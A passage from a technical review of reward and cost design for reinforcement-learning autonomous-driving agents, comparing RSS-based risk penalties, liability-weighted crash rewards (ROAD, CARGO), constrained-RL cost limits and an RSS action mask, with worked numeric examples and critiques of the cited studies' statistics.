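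Suppose the agent passes a parked car with 0.4 metres to spare. The fixed-clearance part of the risk term then subtracts 0.127 per step after weighting. Moving half a metre further away almost eliminates that penalty. It also puts the agent half a metre off the centre of its 3.5-metre-wide lane, but the lane-keeping penalty for that is only 0.018, about a seventh of the clearance penalty.

Leaving the road carries a 50-point penalty, at least as large as the penalty for any collision, so an agent that estimated its returns correctly would not leave the road on purpose to avoid a crash. The exits look more like errors by an agent that has learned to drive closer to the edge and sometimes misjudges where the edge is. A record of the agent's position before each exit could test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

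Abouelazm and colleagues call the rise to 12.8% "slight", but at full density the exits offset more than half of the fall in collisions. They attribute the rise to a necessary trade-off between keeping safe distances and completing the task. That explanation does not fit well, because the style agent had practically no exits at the same density.

Their later results are also evidence against the word "necessary". In the 2026 study that ranks risk above progress, the best agent collided on 17.5%, 31.4% and 35.3% of drives at the same three densities. These rates are close to the 2025 figures, but the agent left the road on 1% of drives or fewer. It used a different learning algorithm and ranked lane keeping above progress, so the comparison doesn't identify what prevented the exits. It does show that an agent can have a similar collision rate while rarely leaving the road.

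The severity of leaving the road depends on what is beside it. Running onto grass at 3 m/s is usually better than hitting another car, but mounting a pavement with people on it may be worse. The experiment had no pedestrians and counted every exit as the same failure. The paper also does not report impact speeds, so the RSS agent's remaining crashes could be more or less severe than the style agent's.

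### How much of the gain comes from RSS

Abouelazm and colleagues added every part of the risk term at once. They didn't train an agent with only the fixed clearances, only time to collision or only headway, so their results don't show how much of the drop in collisions is due to RSS.

The formulas suggest where each part of the penalty could matter. When the agent follows another car at 3 metres, with both travelling at 4 m/s, the RSS part gives a weighted penalty of 0.27 and the fixed clearance adds almost nothing. When the agent passes a parked car, nearly all of the sideways penalty comes from the fixed clearance. When a car approaches from a side road, TTC replaces the RSS distance. RSS would therefore account for much of the improvement if most of the avoided crashes were rear-end collisions, but little of it if most were between crossing vehicles, as one might expect at a junction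 without lights. The paper doesn't show which type was more common, because it reports a single collision rate for all types.

The most useful missing comparison is with an agent that has the fixed clearances and TTC but not the RSS distances. If that agent did as well as the full one, designers could leave out the worst-case formulas and the assumptions about braking and response time behind them. This is quite possible at speeds up to 6 m/s, where the RSS distances are short. But a result from these junctions would not show whether the RSS distances are needed on a motorway, where a fixed clearance of 2 metres would be useless.

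The style reward may also be a weaker baseline than it needed to be. Abouelazm and colleagues tuned the weight of the terminal rewards by experiment and used the same value for every agent, but they don't state which version of the reward they tuned it on. If it was the full version, a different crash penalty might have helped the style agent. Testing a few larger penalties would have shown whether the risk term does something that a better-chosen crash penalty can't.

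The strongest theoretical argument for risk terms is that a crash-only penalty is noisy when crashes are rare. Even a perfect version of this comparison would not test that argument, because the style agent still crashed on between a third and two thirds of its test drives. The risk term reduced collisions among agents that drove poorly, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would help an agent that already drives well.

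### Training luck and the cumulative reward

Two agents trained on the same reward can turn out quite differently because training depends on random starting values and random traffic. For this reason, researchers usually repeat the training with several random *seeds*, the numbers that determine both. Abouelazm and colleagues report no seeds or repeated training runs for the 2025 experiment.

The doubt about these results concerns the training, not the number of test drives. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 667 drives, since one drive in any smaller number would round to 0.2% or more. With that many drives, the margin of error on a collision rate is a few percentage points, much smaller than the drops in the table.

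The 2026 study can be used to estimate how much chance in training might affect the results. It includes an agent trained on a weighted sum that follows the 2025 scheme, including the risk term, with three seeds and three test runs per seed. Its collision rates at the three densities, with their standard deviations, were 25 ± 8%, 47 ± 15% and 54 ± 16%. If the 2025 agents varied as much, the difference between two single agents would have a standard deviation of about 12, 21 and 23 points. The falls of 16, 23 and 24 points are only 1.0 to 1.4 times as large. Assuming a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large at a given density about 8 to 15% of the time.

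This estimate is rough because three seeds are few and the 2026 agent used IQN, an algorithm that may be more or less stable than DQN. The fall at all three densities is weaker support than three independent results would be, because the same trained agents drove at each density and one lucky training run would improve all three results. The risk term probably reduced collisions, since the reward's design would predict a fall, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

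The paper also reports that the full agent had a higher *cumulative reward* (the total reward over a drive). At the lowest density, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.21 for the style agent and −1.07 for the basic one. The paper doesn't state which of the three rewards these totals use. If every agent was scored on the full reward, the full agent had an advantage because it was the only one trained on that reward. If each agent was scored on its own reward, the totals include different terms and aren't comparable.

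The totals also don't fit the published weights. A successful drive earns a terminal reward of at least 25, and a failed one earns at most −25. For an agent that succeeds on 73% of drives, these rewards alone would give a standard deviation of at least 22, but the paper reports 1.53. The metric must therefore leave out the terminal rewards or use a different scale. Either way, it adds little to the success and collision rates, which can be measured without choosing a reward.

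### Later uses of the reward

The 2026 study is the closest thing to a follow-up, but it isn't a replication. Abouelazm and colleagues trained all their agents with the risk term because they were testing how best to combine several objectives, not whether a risk objective helps. Their weighted-sum agent used the same general scheme as the 2025 agent, but with a different algorithm and order of objectives. It succeeded about as often at the lowest density (74% compared with 73%) but less often at full density (43% compared with 48%). It left the road less often, on only 1 to 3% of drives, but had more collisions.

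The study also provides limited evidence on whether agents with higher risk penalties crash more often. A larger version of the weighted-sum agent collected 21 to 23% more risk penalty per drive than the standard version, but crashed slightly less often at the two higher densities. However, its drives also went further, which gave it more time to collect penalties, and the differences in collisions are well within the spread between runs. Risk penalty per metre driven would be a fairer measure.

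Other changes to training can lower collision rates just as much, and to similar levels. At the same conference in 2025, Abouelazm and colleagues presented a method that adapts the training scenarios to the agent's progress. Compared with random scenarios, it lowered collisions from 29% to 20%, from 45% to 32% and from 65% to 44%, with no exits at any density. These figures don't measure the effect of the risk term, because that agent used only a camera and was trained with a third learning algorithm, and the paper doesn't specify its reward. Nobody has reported whether combining the two methods lowers collisions more than either does alone.

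The group did not use the risk term in all its work. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, released a month after that conference, again used seven junctions for training and three for testing, but describes its agent's reward only as a standard driving reward. No group outside FZI appears to have published a test of the 2025 reward.

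## Rewards that consider who caused the danger

An agent is driving at 30 m/s when another car moves into its lane 15 metres ahead, also at 30 m/s. The RSS safe distance is 42 metres, with the same settings as in the earlier car-following example (a response time of 0.5 s and braking of at least 6 m/s² by the agent). A penalty based on distance would penalize the agent immediately, although the other driver is at fault under RSS. A penalty closer to RSS would apply only if the agent then responded badly.

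### Two penalties for one cut-in

Let $g_t$ be the gap at time $t$ and $d_{\min}(t)$ the safe distance at the current speeds. While both cars are in the same lane, the simplest distance penalty is

$$P_{\text{dist}}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_t < d_{\min}(t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response penalty also looks at the acceleration $a_t$ that the agent chooses, and at the time $t_b$ when the danger began:

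$$P_{\text{resp}}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_t < d_{\min}(t) \text{ and } a_t > \bar a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \bar a_t = \begin{cases} a_{\text{max,accel}} & \text{if } t - t_b < \rho \\ -a_{\text{min,brake}} & \text{if } t - t_b \ge \rho \end{cases}$$

The table shows two agents during the cut-in, each making a decision every half second. One brakes at 6 m/s² from the end of the response time until the gap is safe. The other holds its speed.

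| Time | Braking agent: speed | Gap / safe distance | $P_{\text{dist}}$ | $P_{\text{resp}}$ | Steady agent: gap / safe distance | $P_{\text{dist}}$ | $P_{\text{resp}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 15 / 42 m | 1 | 0 | 15 / 42 m | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 15 / 42 m | 1 | 0 | 15 / 42 m | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 s | 27 m/s | 16 / 25 m | 1 | 0 | 15 / 42 m | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 s | 24 m/s | 18 / 10 m | 0 | 0 | 15 / 42 m | 1 | 1 |
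| Total | | | 3 | 0 | | 4 | 3 |

The distance penalty is the same for both agents until 1.5 seconds, so an agent trained on it has to learn that braking reduces the penalty a full second later. The response penalty differs as soon as one agent brakes and the other doesn't, and it is zero for the agent that did everything right.

If the other car brakes at 8 m/s² from 1.5 seconds on, and each agent takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the agent that had already slowed stops 14 metres short of the other car. The agent that kept a steady speed needs a gap of 34 metres but has only 15, so it crashes.

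The response penalty is also crude, because it gives no credit for partial braking. An agent that brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² restores a safe gap about 2.6 seconds after the cut-in, but until then it loses as many points per step as one that doesn't brake at all. A designer could give partial credit by scaling the penalty by $a_t - \bar a_t$.

Calling this penalty "RSS" is also a problem. In a cut-in, the sideways gap becomes unsafe last, so under the basic rules the agent only has to avoid moving sideways towards the other car. The steady agent does that by driving straight. A penalty based only on blame would therefore be zero in every row for both agents, and the crash would be the other driver's fault.

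The duty to brake comes from the fifth RSS rule, on avoidable accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a car to be cautious enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. The response penalty above includes this duty to brake by treating the agent as an ordinary following car from the moment of the cut-in. If a designer leaves the duty out, the reward still covers blame but lacks the part of RSS that prevents this crash.

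### Blame as a filter on test crashes

RSS blame is easier to use in testing, where it helps engineers decide which crashes are worth studying. Corso, Du and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, trained an adversary to make a driving system fail. The car under test follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed set of equations for keeping a safe distance, so it doesn't learn. It approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian wants to cross. The adversary controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

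In ordinary adaptive stress testing, the adversary loses points at each step according to how improbable its action is. If time runs out without a failure, it loses another 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. These penalties favor the most likely way to cause a crash, which is often one the car could not prevent, such as a pedestrian walking into a car that has already stopped.

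Corso and colleagues changed what counts as a failure. RSS classifies the car's behaviour at every time step as proper or improper, and $f_{\text{imp}}$ is the improper share. The adversary's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RSS}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{crash with } f_{\text{imp}} > f_{\text{crit}} \\ -\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}} & \text{time runs out without such a crash} \\ -\mathcal{M}(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

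where $\mathcal{M}$ measures how improbable the adversary's action is and $f_{\text{crit}}$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. The sign in the second line looks like a mistake. As printed, the adversary loses more when the car drives worse, but the accompanying explanation treats improper driving as a sign that a crash is near, which would call for a smaller loss.

Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because the simulated car has no built-in delay, and set the minimum lengthwise braking to 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²). After training, they sampled 1,000 action sequences from each adversary and kept those that ended in a collision. With the ordinary reward, most of the crashes were not the car's fault. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and in most crashes it did so for more than a quarter of the time steps.

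The filter removes crashes like one from the ordinary search, in which the car slows down and the pedestrian walks into its side. The danger comes from sideways movement, so the car behaves properly by not moving sideways, like the steady agent in the cut-in. The filter keeps crashes like one from the RSS search, in which sensor noise leads the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who has stepped out in front of it. An engineer can learn more from the second crash. But the filter discards every crash in which the car is blameless, including one that earlier braking would have prevented, so it can't replace a search for all crashes.

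*AED* (2025), which uses language models to write rewards for finding weaknesses in driving policies, also says that rewards in traffic should account for responsibility.

### ROAD: a crash penalty scaled by liability

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROAD*, use responsibility to train the driving agent itself. Their rules come from Chinese traffic regulations instead of RSS, and they apply only after a crash. The standard penalty of −20 becomes

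$$r_{\text{crash}} = -20 \times \text{liability ratio}$$

with a ratio of 1 if the agent is mainly responsible, 0.5 if responsibility is shared, and 0 if the agent's responsibility is secondary. A driver with secondary responsibility has still done something wrong, but the reward ignores it.

To assign responsibility, Chen and colleagues first had a language model turn the regulations into a *knowledge graph*, a database of linked facts. It holds 93 driving scenes, 92 rules for assigning responsibility and 93 entries listing the information needed for each judgement. For example, a car turning left across oncoming traffic must give way, and the information needed to judge responsibility includes each car's direction and speed.

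A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then identifies the scene in a picture of the crash. The system looks up the matching rules, has the model answer the listed questions from the picture, and passes the answers to a language model that rates the agent's responsibility from 0 to 10. Calling these models after every simulated crash would be expensive, so Chen and colleagues used them to label about 13,600 images and trained a smaller image classifier on those labels. The classifier supplies the liability ratio during the agent's training.

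They trained agents in the MetaDrive simulator, five times with each reward at intersections and five times at roundabouts. They report how drives ended and how responsibility was divided among the crashes. Multiplying the two gives the number of crashes of each kind per 100 drives:

| Per 100 drives | Intersection, uniform penalty | Intersection, ROAD | Roundabout, uniform penalty | Roundabout, ROAD |
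|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 65.0 | 73.2 | 42.8 | 54.0 |
| All crashes | 35.0 | 26.8 | 56.8 | 45.6 |
| Agent mainly responsible | 20.0 | 11.7 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| Shared responsibility | 3.1 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Other driver mainly responsible | 12.0 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 17.3 |

Total crashes fell by about a fifth, and the entire reduction was in crashes where the agent was mainly or equally responsible. Crashes that were mainly the other driver's fault became slightly more frequent. This is expected if the agent is not penalized for them, but the increases are small and the paper does not report how much results varied between training runs, so they may be due to chance.

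The agents' behaviour fits the same pattern. In selected test drives, the ROAD agent waited for oncoming traffic before turning left and gave way to cars already on the roundabout. At a crossroads where cars from the right had to yield, it drove straight on with less hesitation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agent expecting the other driver to be mainly responsible for a collision.

The labels are a weak point. The full labelling procedure was right in 79% of the 101 intersection crashes and 78% of the 223 roundabout crashes in the validation sets, compared with 63% and 69% for GPT-4o without the knowledge graph. If every error swapped the highest and lowest penalties, a crash that was the agent's fault would carry an average penalty of about 16, and a blameless one about 4. The difference would shrink from 20 points to 12, before counting the classifier's own mistakes. A still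 picture also can't show how fast the cars were going or whether either driver tried to brake, and both are needed to assign blame under RSS.

Chen and colleagues don't explain how they judged responsibility in the test crashes. If they used the classifier that set the training penalty, some of the shift in responsibility could come from agents that learned to crash in ways the classifier labels as not their fault. The drop in total crashes doesn't depend on how responsibility was judged. Newer systems may label responsibility better. *AITP* (2026) gives a multimodal model the most relevant clauses of traffic law, and *TrafficRAG* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds similar past cases. Li and colleagues describe noisy video and insufficient legal grounding as the main limits of language models in this task.

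Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *GIFT Associate Professor Songan Zhang's Team Publishes Paper on Traffic Regulation Knowledge-Driven Reward Design* (2026) warns that too severe a uniform crash penalty can produce a "frozen robot", an agent that avoids every interaction. No more than 0.4% of drives timed out under either reward in this experiment, so neither produced a frozen robot. The university also reports, without giving figures, that tests with different penalty sizes showed that a heavier penalty is not equivalent to weighting by responsibility.

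ROAD still penalizes only crashes, and about half of them now go unpenalized. It changes which crashes the agent tries to avoid but gives the agent no earlier warning.

### CARGO: risk that a vehicle could have avoided

In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) assign responsibility before a crash, based on whether the vehicle could have chosen a safer action. They train several vehicles together to merge from a motorway ramp among simulated human drivers. Each vehicle must keep a cost below a limit. This cost combines collisions with the inverse of the time to collision with the nearest vehicles ahead and behind, and doesn't use RSS distances.

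Because the cost includes traffic from behind, a vehicle can incur it just by being in front of someone who is driving too fast. Teng and colleagues therefore separate the vehicle that bears the cost from the one that caused it. They do this in four steps:

1. For each action a vehicle could take, such as accelerating or changing lane, a generative model produces eight possible futures for every vehicle, each five steps long.
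2. A second model predicts the cost of each future. The average of the worst two is the action's *tail risk*.
3. A safe reference policy takes the vehicle's current action probabilities and shifts them towards actions with lower tail risk.
4. The vehicle is responsible for the amount by which the tail risk of its actual action exceeds the average under the reference policy. If there is no excess, its responsibility is zero.

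In symbols, if $\pi(a)$ is the current probability of action $a$ and $\rho(a)$ its tail risk (not the response time here), the reference policy and the responsibility for one step are

$$\pi^{\diamond}(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\rho(a)}, \qquad \chi = \Big[\rho(a_{\text{actual}}) - \sum_a \pi^{\diamond}(a)\,\rho(a)\Big]_+$$

The full version adds up this excess over all affected vehicles, weighting each by how strongly the acting vehicle influences it, and averages the total over the drive.

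For example, a vehicle can accelerate, with a tail risk of 3, or brake, with a tail risk of 1, and it currently does each half the time. The reference policy brakes with probability 0.88 and has an average risk of 1.24. The vehicle is responsible for 1.76 of the risk if it accelerates and none if it brakes. If both actions had a risk of 3, it would be responsible for none of the risk, because it couldn't have avoided the danger.

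Under this test, the steady agent in the cut-in would be responsible for not braking, even though the other driver created the danger. But responsibility depends on the vehicle's own habits, so a vehicle that has learned to drive recklessly is responsible for very little. If the vehicle in the example accelerates 99% of the time, the reference policy also accelerates most of the time, and the responsibility for accelerating falls from 1.76 to 0.14.

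The influence weights can also be wrong. Teng and colleagues tested them on three simulated vehicles that shared a hidden preference for the same manoeuvre. Vehicle A affected B, and B affected C. When these influences were fairly strong, the method reported a false link at most 1% of the time. At the weakest setting, it falsely reported a direct effect of A on C in 68% of cases. Such errors could assign a vehicle part of the responsibility for danger it did not cause.

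The algorithm uses responsibility to constrain policy updates, not to calculate the reward. It first looks for an update that raises the reward and, if the predicted costs are within their limits, accepts it regardless of responsibility. Otherwise it looks for a safer update and requires larger reductions in risk from the vehicles that bear more responsibility. If it can't meet those requirements, it relaxes them and eventually drops them.

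At the highest density, with eight to ten vehicles on the road, CARGO crashed in 4.7% of drives, compared with 10.7% for the best of seven other methods. It completed the merge in 31% of drives, compared with 18.7% for the best alternative. Nearly two thirds of its drives therefore ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge.

The most relevant comparison is with a version that keeps everything else but divides responsibility equally among the vehicles:

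| Density | Responsibility | Success | Crash | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Equal | 59.3% | 7.0% | 16.2 m/s |
| Low | By avoidable risk | 88.0% | 2.0% | 24.9 m/s |
| Medium | Equal | 49.7% | 5.3% | 16.7 m/s |
| Medium | By avoidable risk | 50.7% | 2.7% | 22.8 m/s |
| High | Equal | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 m/s |
| High | By avoidable risk | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 m/s |

The clearest effect is on speed. Vehicles drive 6 to 9 m/s faster when responsibility is assigned according to avoidable risk, which supports the view that correcting every vehicle equally makes blameless ones needlessly cautious. The effect on crashes is smaller, and at the highest density the 2-point difference is within the spread between runs. The results come from three random seeds and a single merging layout, and Teng and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the accuracy of its learned models.

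### Crashes that others cause and the agent could prevent

Blame-based rewards spare the agent penalties for danger it did not cause, but they can also remove its reason to protect itself from other people's mistakes. The size of this effect depends on what else the agent loses in a crash. In ROAD, a crash ends the drive, so the agent also loses the 40 points for arriving. Leaving aside progress rewards and discounting, a crash lowers the return by 60 points if the agent is mainly responsible and by 40 if the other driver is.

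Suppose the agent has right of way at a junction, but another car may fail to yield. Slowing down would prevent a crash and would lose the agent 1 point. With the uniform penalty, the agent should slow down if the chance of a crash is above 1.7%. With ROAD, it should slow down only if the chance is above 2.5%, so it accepts more risk of a blameless crash. (ROAD also deducts 20 points when a drive ends early. If that includes crashes, the thresholds are 1.25% and 1.7%.) If the drive continued after a crash and nothing else in the reward discouraged collisions, the agent with ROAD would have no reason to slow down.

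Penalizing a truly unavoidable crash lowers the return of every policy equally, so it makes learning noisier but doesn't change which policy is best. This weakens the usual argument for waiving the penalty, which is that the agent shouldn't be penalized for something it couldn't help. The penalty changes the agent's behaviour only where the agent can affect the risk, and a designer would usually want that change. The exception is when the agent can lower the risk only by giving up on driving, which is the frozen robot problem.

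Cosner and colleagues divide responsibility among drivers rather than assigning each one full blame or none. The shares must add up to at least what the drivers would contribute if they divided the task equally, so one driver can do less only if another does more. This prevents each driver from leaving the problem to the other. However, the condition is a constraint on control, not a reward, and a driver who cuts in has already failed to do their share.

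A simpler compromise for a reward is to keep the full penalty for every crash and consider responsibility only in the risk penalty that comes before it. In the cut-in, the braking agent would then lose nothing. The steady agent would lose 3 points in the first 1.5 seconds, plus the full crash penalty if the other car braked. The agent would thus be penalized for failing to respond to the cut-in, but not for the cut-in itself. Neither ROAD nor CARGO tests this combination, and Corso and colleagues use the RSS proper response only to judge a car that doesn't learn.

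## RSS as a separate cost or a filter on actions

If RSS violations are penalized in the reward, the designer has to guess the right penalty weight in advance. If violations are a separate cost with a limit, the training algorithm finds the weight instead. RSS can also work as an *action filter*, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out.

### Letting the algorithm set the price

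An RSS cost can either count violations or measure them. While the agent follows another car in its lane, with a gap of $g_t$ and a safe distance of $d_{\min}(t)$, the two versions are

$$c^{\text{count}}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_t < d_{\min}(t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c^{\text{graded}}_t = \left[1 - \frac{g_t}{d_{\min}(t)}\right]_+$$

The first version assigns a cost of 1 per second of driving at both three quarters and one quarter of the safe distance. The second version assigns 0.25 at three quarters and 0.75 at one quarter.

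Suppose each drive offers four chances to overtake, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and every overtake takes two seconds inside the safe distance of the car ahead. The agent can pull out late, at a quarter of the safe distance, or early, at three quarters, which loses it 1 point. The limit $d$ is 4 for the counted cost and 2 for the graded one. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

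$$\lambda \leftarrow \left[\lambda + 0.2\,(J_C - d)\right]_+$$

If the agent adapts fully between updates, and leaving out discounting, the first three updates are:

| Cost | Update | $\lambda$ | What the agent does | Total cost | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 1 | 0 | Four late overtakes | 8 | 0.8 |
| Counted | 2 | 0.8 | Three late overtakes | 6 | 1.2 |
| Counted | 3 | 1.2 | Two late overtakes | 4 | 1.2 |
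| Graded | 1 | 0 | Four late overtakes | 6 | 0.8 |
| Graded | 2 | 0.8 | Three late overtakes | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Graded | 3 | 1.3 | Three early overtakes | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Pulling out early does not lower the counted cost, so the agent meets the limit by giving up the two least valuable overtakes and makes the others as tightly as before. With the graded cost, it keeps three overtakes and leaves three times as much room. But the graded cost penalizes small violations only lightly, so a limit of 2 would also allow 20 seconds at nine tenths of the safe distance.

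The size of the updates also matters. With 0.4 instead of 0.2, the multiplier for the counted cost would rise to 1.6, fall to 0.8 and return to 1.6, so the agent would alternate between one overtake and three without settling on two.

### What a limit on the average allows

The limit applies to the expected cost. A policy that keeps its distance on nine drives out of ten and spends 40 seconds too close on the tenth has an average cost of 4, so it meets the limit. Because costs are never negative, the limit does restrict how often bad drives can happen. By Markov's inequality, the total cost $C$ of a drive satisfies

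$$P(C \ge k) \le \frac{d}{k}$$

To ensure that at most one drive in a million includes a full second of violation, the designer would have to set the limit at one millionth. The algorithm would then need millions of drives to check whether the policy meets that limit, which is the same difficulty that rare crashes cause.

A limit of zero doesn't work either, because the cost can't fall below it and so the multiplier can never fall. Other drivers can make even a generous limit impossible to meet. In the earlier cut-in example, an agent that braked correctly still spent 1.5 seconds inside the safe distance. Three such cut-ins per drive add 4.5 to the cost, which exceeds the limit of 4 however well the agent responds. The multiplier then rises by at least 0.1 at every update, and the agent gives up more and more useful driving to avoid a cost it didn't cause. Counting only improper responses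 would solve this.

Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, which they first presented in 2023, use a cost with a similar property. They define a *safety index*, which is positive in unsafe states:

$$\phi(s) = (\sigma + d_{\min})^n - d^n - k\dot d$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the other vehicle, $\dot d$ is the rate at which it changes, $d_{\min}$ is a fixed minimum distance, and the designer chooses $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$. The cost of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is

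$$c = \max\{\phi(s') - \max\{\phi(s) - \eta,\, 0\},\ -0.1\}$$

If $\eta = 1$ and the index is 10, the agent avoids a cost by lowering the index to 9 or less, while leaving it at 10 incurs a cost of 1. So after a cut-in, the agent stops incurring costs as soon as it is recovering fast enough. Fischer and colleagues suggest reformulating the index along the lines of RSS, but they didn't test that version.

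They also replaced the single multiplier with one that depends on the state. It should be zero where the agent is safe and grow without limit where no safe action remains, so that the constraint applies in each state and not just on average. In a simulation of a three-lane motorway, this roughly halved the failure rate by the end of training, compared with the same algorithm without the cost. The agent still crashed or left the road on 31% of 1,000 test drives in light traffic and 54% of 1,000 in dense traffic. Adding a conventional planner that used the agent's path as its starting point lowered these rates to 22% and 35%. The agent had to learn both the policy and the multiplier from experience, and neither was accurate enough to enforce the constraint in every state.

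### Costs and predictions that look ahead

The RSS formula for following another car considers only braking, although a driver can often avoid an obstacle by steering. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* uses a cost that allows for both. It starts from a number $h$ that is negative while the car is stable and clear of the obstacle, and positive once it hits the obstacle or becomes unstable. The *reachability value* $V$ is the highest $h$ that the car will reach over a fixed period if it responds as well as possible to the worst disturbance. The cost is

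$$c = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{V}{\epsilon}\right)\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how quickly the cost rises to 1.

In the simulation, the obstacle is at the 40-metre mark on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, where a car travelling at 15 m/s needs at least 38 metres to stop. If the car starts at the 0-metre mark, the gap is only about 35 metres, because the car and the obstacle are each 5 metres long in the model. An RSS cost would therefore apply from the first step, while the reachability cost stays at zero as long as the car can still steer around the obstacle.

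The researchers estimated $V$ from more than 300 emergency manoeuvres by five professional drivers. They trained one agent with this cost and another with a cost based on the current value of $h$, which stays at or near zero until the car is about to hit the obstacle or lose stability. Over ten random seeds, neither agent collided. The first always passed the obstacle and reached its target, while the second did so in 70% of runs. If each seed gave one run, chance alone would give the first agent a lead this large about one time in ten. The forward-looking cost may have helped the car recover after swerving, but the test could not show whether it reduces collisions, because neither agent had any.

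A third agent kept the forward-looking cost but used the ordinary multiplier update, without the damping that Stooke and colleagues had proposed. It reached the target in 90% of runs. On a slippery test track, a real car running the first agent's policy swerved more smoothly than one using a conventional planner. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for the car using the conventional planner.

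The 2025 study *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* keeps a sparse cost for crashing or leaving the road, but also gives the agent an estimate of how soon a violation will occur. After each drive, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps until the next violation, up to 60. For example, if the agent crashes at step 100, the state at step 90 gets the label 10. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and the policy receives the predictions as an extra input.

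Such a warning depends on the agent's past experience. If an agent has tailgated for thousands of steps and no car ahead has braked hard, the network will predict no violation, whereas an RSS cost would apply immediately.

The researchers tested five algorithms on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion and NuPlan data sets. The predictions lowered the average cost in seven of the ten combinations, but the success rate also rose in only four of those seven. In one of the other three, the average cost rose from 2.5 to 5.2. The researchers trained each agent only four times, and their significance tests compare drives rather than training runs, so luck in training could explain some of the differences.

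The predictions helped most clearly when the researchers added noise to the lidar readings. One algorithm's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 without the predictions but stayed below 3 with them. Average costs are a poor guide to single drives, however. The algorithm with the highest success rate on the Waymo data had an average cost of 1.25, but the standard deviation between drives was 5.57.

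### An RSS mask on five actions

A filter can act on each decision separately, so it avoids the problem of averages. He, Huang and Lv (2024) built a filter from RSS in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their agent chooses whether to move one lane left or right, keep its current state, accelerate at 1.47 m/s², or brake at 2 m/s².

The policy gives each action a score, and a *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. Before that step, the mask adds zero to the score of every permitted action and minus infinity to the others:

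$$\pi_{\text{safe}} = \text{softmax}(\text{scores} + M), \qquad M_a \in \{0, -\infty\}$$

Suppose the policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, keep its current state with probability 0.2, and choose each of the other three actions with probability 0.1. If the mask removes acceleration, the other probabilities double, to 0.4 and 0.2.

To decide what to remove, the mask compares gaps with a version of the RSS distance that omits the response time and lets braking build up gradually instead:

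$$D_{\min} = v_r T + \tfrac{1}{2}a_r T^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}jT^3 + \frac{(v_r + a_r T - \tfrac{1}{2}jT^2)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The rear car starts at speed $v_r$ with acceleration $a_r$. It reduces its acceleration at rate $j$ for $T$ seconds, until it is braking at $b_r$. The front car starts at speed $v_f$ and brakes at $b_f$. For lane changes, He and colleagues multiply this distance by a factor greater than 1 instead of using the RSS formula for sideways movement.

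| Gap at or below the required distance | Action removed |
|---|---|
| To the car ahead | Accelerating |
| To the car behind | Braking |
| To either car in the left lane | Moving left |
| To either car in the right lane | Moving right |

The mask always lets the agent keep its current state, so it never forces the agent to brake, even when RSS would require it. An agent that is too close to a slower car can therefore hold its speed and get even closer without violating the mask.

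The second row conflicts with RSS more directly, because the mask forbids the agent to brake when someone tailgates it, even though RSS makes the tailgater responsible for keeping that gap. Suppose the agent drives at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 25 m/s, with a tailgater behind and traffic on both sides. The mask only lets the agent keep its current speed and lane, so it will hit the car ahead in six seconds unless one of the other cars makes room. In the simulation the tailgater probably would, because the other vehicles follow rules that keep them at a safe distance.

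The safe distance also depends on how hard the agent can brake. With both cars at 30 m/s, $b_f = 8$ m/s² and $j = 10$ m/s³, the formula gives 172 metres for this agent, which can brake at only 2 m/s², but 62 metres for a car that can brake at 4 m/s². A mask that assumed the stronger braking would let the agent drive 110 metres too close.

### Zero collisions in simulation

He and colleagues kept the mask active during both training and testing. Alongside the agent, they trained an adversary that disturbs the agent's observations and models unfavourable changes in the environment, so the agent learns a policy that is robust to both. They compared the result with three standard algorithms (D3QN, PPO and SAC) and with OARL, which also trains against disturbed observations but has no RSS mask.

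All agents were trained in medium traffic on a simulated motorway, with five random seeds, and were tested in light, medium and dense traffic. In each test condition, each seed's agent completed 100 drives of up to 200 seconds. An adversary disturbed the agents' observations in half of the conditions.

| Agent | Collisions per 10 drives, light traffic | Dense traffic | Dense traffic with disturbed observations | Average speed, dense traffic |
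|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 0.68 | 2.84 | 6.24 | 21.8 m/s |
| PPO | 0.88 | 4.24 | 9.92 | 30.1 m/s |
| SAC | 0.06 | 0.72 | 6.42 | 25.8 m/s |
| OARL | 0.02 | 2.18 | 1.58 | 31.7 m/s |
| With RSS mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.9 m/s |

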